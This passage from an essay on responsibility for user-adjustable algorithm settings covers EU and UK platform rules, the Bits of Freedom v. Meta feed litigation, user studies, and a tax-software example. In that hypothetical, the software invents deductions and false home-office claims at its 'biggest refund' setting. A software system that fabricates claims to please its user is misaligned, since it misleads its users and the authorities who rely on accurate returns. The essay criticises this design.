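Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because a machine can't answer to society. But engineers and managers are people too, so this is no reason to hold only the operator accountable. She also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and newspapers blamed the computer after investigators had spent months looking into the causes. A similar inquiry would be possible for dials if companies recorded what each setting changed and let users and investigators see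 the record.

### What the law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms which factors matter most in their recommendation rankings, why they matter, and how users can change those factors. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must also offer recommendations that aren't based on analyzing a person's data (profiling). Neither article requires platforms to offer sliders or publish exact preference weights.

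The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested these rules in September 2025 by suing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, Meta had hidden the feed that doesn't use profiling behind a logo. People who chose that feed lost direct access to features such as private messages, and the app returned to Meta's usual feed each time they opened it.

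On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice in place and make the option easy to reach. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that the court rejected the idea that people had changed their minds just because they had moved to another part of the app. According to IRIS Merlin, a European media law service, the court considered the constant resetting of that choice a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates or wears down users.

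Meta had told the court the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it introduced them on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. About 4% of users didn't get them until at least mid-March. On March 10, an appeals court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta had withdrawn its main objections the day before the hearing, leaving only procedural ones, so the appeal hardly tested how the first court had read the law.

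Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reports that Meta still believes it complies with the law and planned to contest the ruling in full proceedings. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, where the appeal was still pending at the end of July. The order applies only in the Netherlands, and the European Commission hasn't issued detailed guidance on what Article 27 requires.

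The ruling fits two of the conditions for fair blame. A choice that disappears whenever the app closes isn't really under the user's control, and a feed that makes messages harder to reach is a poor alternative for anyone who relies on those messages.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires the largest services to give adults optional tools for avoiding certain legal content, such as posts that encourage self-harm or abuse people because of their race, and for filtering out users who haven't verified their identity. SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026) gives Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat as examples of such services.

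These duties aren't yet in force. Ofcom, the regulator, published its list of services on July 10, 2026, and consulted until October 2 on a draft code with eight measures to give users more control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on Additional Duties Code of Practice* (2026). The final code is due by mid-2027, and Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* explains that the duties won't apply before then.

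A platform that offers user controls still has other legal duties. The British rules on illegal content already apply, whatever filters a person chooses. In the EU, very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks that their designs create. In July 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta hadn't properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalized recommendations. By then, Meta already offered Instagram users a topic list and a chronological feed. The finding isn't final, but it shows that the Commission doesn't regard such controls as enough by themselves.

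A user's setting could still reduce the compensation they receive if they sue, because courts in many countries award less when the injured person's own carelessness contributed to the harm.

### The case for giving people the dial

Without a dial, the company still chooses the weights, and users have no say. A comedian in India, interviewed by Jhaver and colleagues, objected to leaving these choices to a mostly white team in another part of the world. When Intel presented Bleep, many people mocked its slider for racism. But a trans woman who heard abuse in almost every game welcomed it, because she could block the words without muting people one by one. Jhaver and colleagues also cite a survey of 983 American adults in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting for hate speech to the platform's standard rules.

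People may also want things that their behavior doesn't reveal. In *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, Harambam and Makhortykh (2019) met with four groups of Dutch readers, 21 people in all, to discuss a prototype news site. Readers could adjust their topics or choose between characters such as the Explorer, which looks for unfamiliar subjects, and the Diplomat, which includes news from the other political side. They valued being able to influence the algorithm, especially to pursue a personal goal.

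The readers only watched a demonstration with placeholder text, so we don't know how often they would have used these controls. Some doubted they would bother. One warned that such controls would give people only "an illusion of transparency and control" while the company kept collecting data to sell advertising.

A dial also gives people something specific to challenge. Anyone could select the other feed in Meta's app, close the app and reopen it, so Bits of Freedom could show that the app dropped the user's choice. Researchers could test TikTok's "Not Interested" button in a similar way. A hidden weight that a company can change at any time is much harder to challenge. But the company has to state clearly what the control is supposed to do, because nobody can prove that a slider marked "better" has failed.

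Respect for users is another reason to let them control their settings. We usually let adults make choices that others consider foolish, partly because being responsible for one's own life is valuable in itself. A company that removed every setting somebody might misuse would be treating all its users like children.

These are good reasons to offer dials, but they don't justify shifting the blame to users. People can have a right to choose how cautious their tax software is, and the company can still be at fault for letting the software invent deductions.

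### Who should pay the penalty?

The designer's case depends on details that the slider's position doesn't show. The table compares two ways the company could have built the same product.

| Condition | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Could the designer foresee the false claim? | Hardly, because the label mentions only a bigger refund | Yes, because the software lists "home office: no evidence found" and asks for confirmation |
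| Could the designer change the setting in time? | No, because the software files the return at once | Yes, at any point before filing |
| Was there an acceptable alternative? | Not really, because "accurate" leaves out many lawful deductions | Yes, because another setting finds every lawful deduction |

In version A, the designer could reasonably have assumed that "biggest refund" meant a more thorough search for lawful deductions. The company deserves nearly all of the blame because it chose to put honesty and money on one scale, when honesty should have been a fixed requirement. In version B, a designer who confirms a home office that doesn't exist is lying, and the slider doesn't excuse that.

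The company still bears some responsibility in Version B. If its software suggests false claims to thousands of people, some will confirm them out of haste or trust, and the company can foresee this better than any single user.

What the designer knew also matters in version A. Suppose a friend had told the designer that the software invents deductions at high settings, and the designer turned it up and avoided looking at the return. The designer could then foresee the result quite well and chose not to check. The dice experiments seem to have encouraged this kind of convenient ignorance. Both the designer and the company would deserve blame.

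In every version, the designer should pay the $900, because it was always owed. The $180 penalty, however, is for carelessness or dishonesty. In version A, where the friend gave no warning, a fair system would waive the penalty or let the designer recover it from the company. Whether the law allows either depends on the country and on the contract the designer accepted when installing the software.
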